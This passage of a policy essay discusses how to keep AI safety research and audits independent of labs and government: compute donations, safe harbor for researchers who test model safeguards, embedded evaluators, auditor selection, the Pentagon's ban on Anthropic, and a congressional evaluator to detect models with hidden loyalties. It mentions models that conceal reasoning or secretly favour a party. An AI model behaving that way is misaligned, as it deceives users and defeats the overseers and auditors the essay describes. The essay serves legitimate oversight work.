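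Companies donated much of what the pilot offered at its launch. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic offered access to Claude for up to ten researchers working on climate change, which did not help anyone who wanted to study Claude's safety. By limiting what a donation can be used for, a donor can influence which questions researchers study without seeing their proposals.

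The pilot is far too small for safety experiments at frontier scale. If NSF spent the pilot's entire $30 million for fiscal 2026 on advanced chips at $2.50 an hour, it could rent about 1,400 of them for a year. Frontier labs train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more. A university team could use the pilot to train small models with and without a suspected cause of deception, but not to repeat the experiment on a model comparable to a lab's newest.

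Donated credits rarely give access to a closed model's internals either. NSF has supported two better options that use open models. It gave a project led by Northeastern University $9 million to run large open models that researchers can inspect and alter remotely, without needing their own supercomputer. In 2025, NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million for the nonprofit Ai2 to build models with public weights, code and training data. Researchers can search that data for the cause of a strange behavior, as the successful teams could in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit.

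Nvidia is supplying about half of the Ai2 money, and it benefits when more people train models. But no company can revoke access to weights and data that are already public, so this is probably the most secure access an agency can buy for research that doesn't need the most capable model.

### The right to test and to publish

A researcher who has access to a company's model may still have to worry about losing it. AI companies' terms of service can forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what a robustness researcher does. The company could close her account or, in an extreme case, sue her. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind companies, and testing a model for deception may not count as security research.

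In 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts. Companies worry that attackers would claim to be researchers. That risk is real if the promise covers the whole public, but much smaller if it covers only federally funded researchers, whom an agency has already vetted. An agency could give the developer a list of approved projects and require it to keep their accounts open, ideally as a condition of buying the model.

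Publication needs separate protection. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government is supposed to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify research that needs to be kept secret. This protects researchers from officials, but not from a company that supplied a model on the condition that it approve the paper.

An agency that refuses a developer this veto can still protect legitimate secrets. For example, it could give the developer 30 days to identify customer data or trade secrets in a draft, and allow a longer delay for a flaw that attackers could exploit. The researcher would remove only that material, and the developer would have no say over her conclusions. If she and the developer disagreed about a passage, an official with no role in buying the model could decide.

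### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. On October 15, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

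METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the removed material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Such an objection warns readers even when they can't judge the removal themselves.

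Not every evaluator has these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without permission. At the lowest level, organizations such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. An agency that relies on an outside review of Claude should ask which level of access the reviewer had.

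Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR seems well placed to meet them. In August, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could operate without any one lab's goodwill. Accenture, another of the evaluators, is a harder case because it formed a business group with Anthropic in 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on this income, but it would still lose business if it found Claude unsafe.

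Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't send its examiners home, Anthropic could end METR's access, although the public would probably notice. METR's staff will also spend their days with Anthropic employees, who may become friends or offer them jobs. Rotating the team every year or two would help, but it would also remove people who had learned how the company works.

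OpenAI has promised a similar approach. The best feature for federally funded research to copy is the combination of deep access and a right to publish, since a university usually gets at most one of these. An agency could fund a few academics to work inside a lab on the same terms, paying them through their universities so that the lab never becomes their employer.

### Who pays the auditor

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company voluntarily agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The published wording, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point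 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, doesn't specify who pays the auditor.

AI companies will probably choose their own auditors. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor" by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their board committees will aim to meet by January 31 to review compliance. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore ask several firms how they would test its models and hire the least demanding one.

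People in the audit business have noticed this too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the deal, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both authors work for firms that could profit from the audits, but their concern is reasonable because a firm that charges for three months of testing will struggle to compete with one that charges for two weeks.

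An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how pollution auditors are paid can matter a great deal. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a study published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

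The economists introduced these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. A smokestack is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model conceals its reasoning. But the labs could copy the arrangement without a new law by paying into a fund that assigns the auditors. Anthropic has called for pooled funding and for safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

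The Great American AI Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require audits of large frontier developers. The developers would hire the auditors, but the auditors would need a federal license. *The Auditor*, a post on the programming site DEV Community, objects that the people able to audit a frontier model either came from a lab or could work at one. The same shortage of independent experts makes it hard to find reviewers for interpretability proposals. Licensing won't create more experts, though federal grants to train them eventually could.

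### The government as a customer

Paying auditors and researchers with public money makes them less dependent on the labs, but the government has interests of its own. It funds research on frontier models, buys the models and tests them. An official who has given every employee a chatbot won't welcome a study showing that the chatbot hides its mistakes. A lab that wants government business also has a reason to avoid offending officials, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

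Anthropic held one of the four $200 million Pentagon agreements. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful use". On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under a 2018 law, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

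The government had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and the company challenged the two designations in different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the second statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She ruled that the statute didn't apply to a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

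On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, had done this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

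Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, civilian agencies such as HHS can buy Claude, but the exclusion from defense work still applies.

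The Pentagon reasonably argues that a commander needs to know software will work in an emergency, and the majority noted that Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested. But the department could have just stopped buying Claude. The designation also forces other companies to stop using Claude in their defense work, which puts much more pressure on Anthropic than losing one customer would.

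The majority's reasoning could also affect safety research, because much of alignment is training a model to do some things and refuse others. Suppose a federally funded study finds that a model gives dangerous help with weapons, and the lab trains it to refuse. If the model then also refuses something the military wants, officials could cite this ruling. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the decision may apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

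The ban might even prevent research on Claude. If a university team's DARPA contract forbids using Anthropic's products, the team could have trouble testing Claude, even to find its faults. DARPA could presumably seek an exception, but the team would then need permission from the department that imposed the ban.

This dispute can prove only a limited amount, because the Pentagon wanted to change the terms of use and there is no evidence that it tried to change a research finding. Anthropic also hasn't given in, which shows that a large lab can withstand this pressure, but a nonprofit evaluator that received most of its income from one agency would be in a much weaker position.

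### An evaluator that answers to Congress

Dillingham and colleagues propose a congressional evaluator that would check models for hidden loyalties to the executive branch. It could be housed in an existing congressional agency, such as GAO, or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. The evaluator would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

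Executive agencies have good reason to check whether a model secretly favors its developer or a foreign government, but less reason to check whether it favors the president. They can also pressure a lab in ways other than canceling a contract. The Commerce Department controls export licenses for chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. A lab might adjust its models to please officials without anyone asking it to.

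No lab is known to have built a hidden loyalty into a model. Still, the concern is easier to take seriously after the Pentagon punished Anthropic over restrictions on its model. A separate evaluator could also help the labs, since a company pressured to add a hidden loyalty could truthfully warn officials that someone would probably find it.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove, so a congressional team could test a model and publish a warning, but probably couldn't order an agency to stop using it. Testing and warnings may be enough, since GAO also relies mostly on reports and recommendations.

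A more serious problem is that Congress isn't neutral either. Its staff use the same models, and a majority from the president's party might not want to investigate him. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment after a change of majority, so it could also close a new team that angered influential members. Congress could reduce these risks by giving the team's director a long fixed term and the minority party the right to request tests.

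The team would also need the models' weights and training data, as the hidden-objective audit suggests. Dillingham and colleagues want the team to have legal authority to test models and propose that outside researchers start auditing commercial versions in the meantime. Those researchers would mostly have to rely on text alone, so they might find a crude political bias but would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty, especially one that existed only in a version built for the government.

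An evaluator outside the executive branch could also be useful in other disputes. In 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after release, on national security grounds. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reports that Anthropic disputed the danger and complained that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. CAISI could have examined the model, but it is part of the government that gave the order. A congressional team with security clearances could have reviewed the evidence without relying on either side's account.

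### What Congress is considering

Several proposals would change who pays for research and testing or who controls access. None appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Compulsory audits twice a year by licensed outside organizations, with $100 million a year for the program | Released June 4, 2026 |
| House bill on CAISI | A statute for the center and authority for its funding | A House committee advanced it in June 2026 |
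| CREATE AI Act | A permanent legal basis for the National AI Research Resource | Reintroduced in the House in March 2025 |
| Fiscal 2027 appropriations | CAISI's budget, if Congress grants the requested increase | Unfinished |

The audit bill would probably have the largest effect on the labs, while the CREATE AI Act would do more for university researchers. A statute could protect CAISI's independence by requiring the center to publish results and limiting the reasons for firing its director, but a larger budget alone would not.

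None of these proposals would create the congressional evaluator that Dillingham and colleagues want. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
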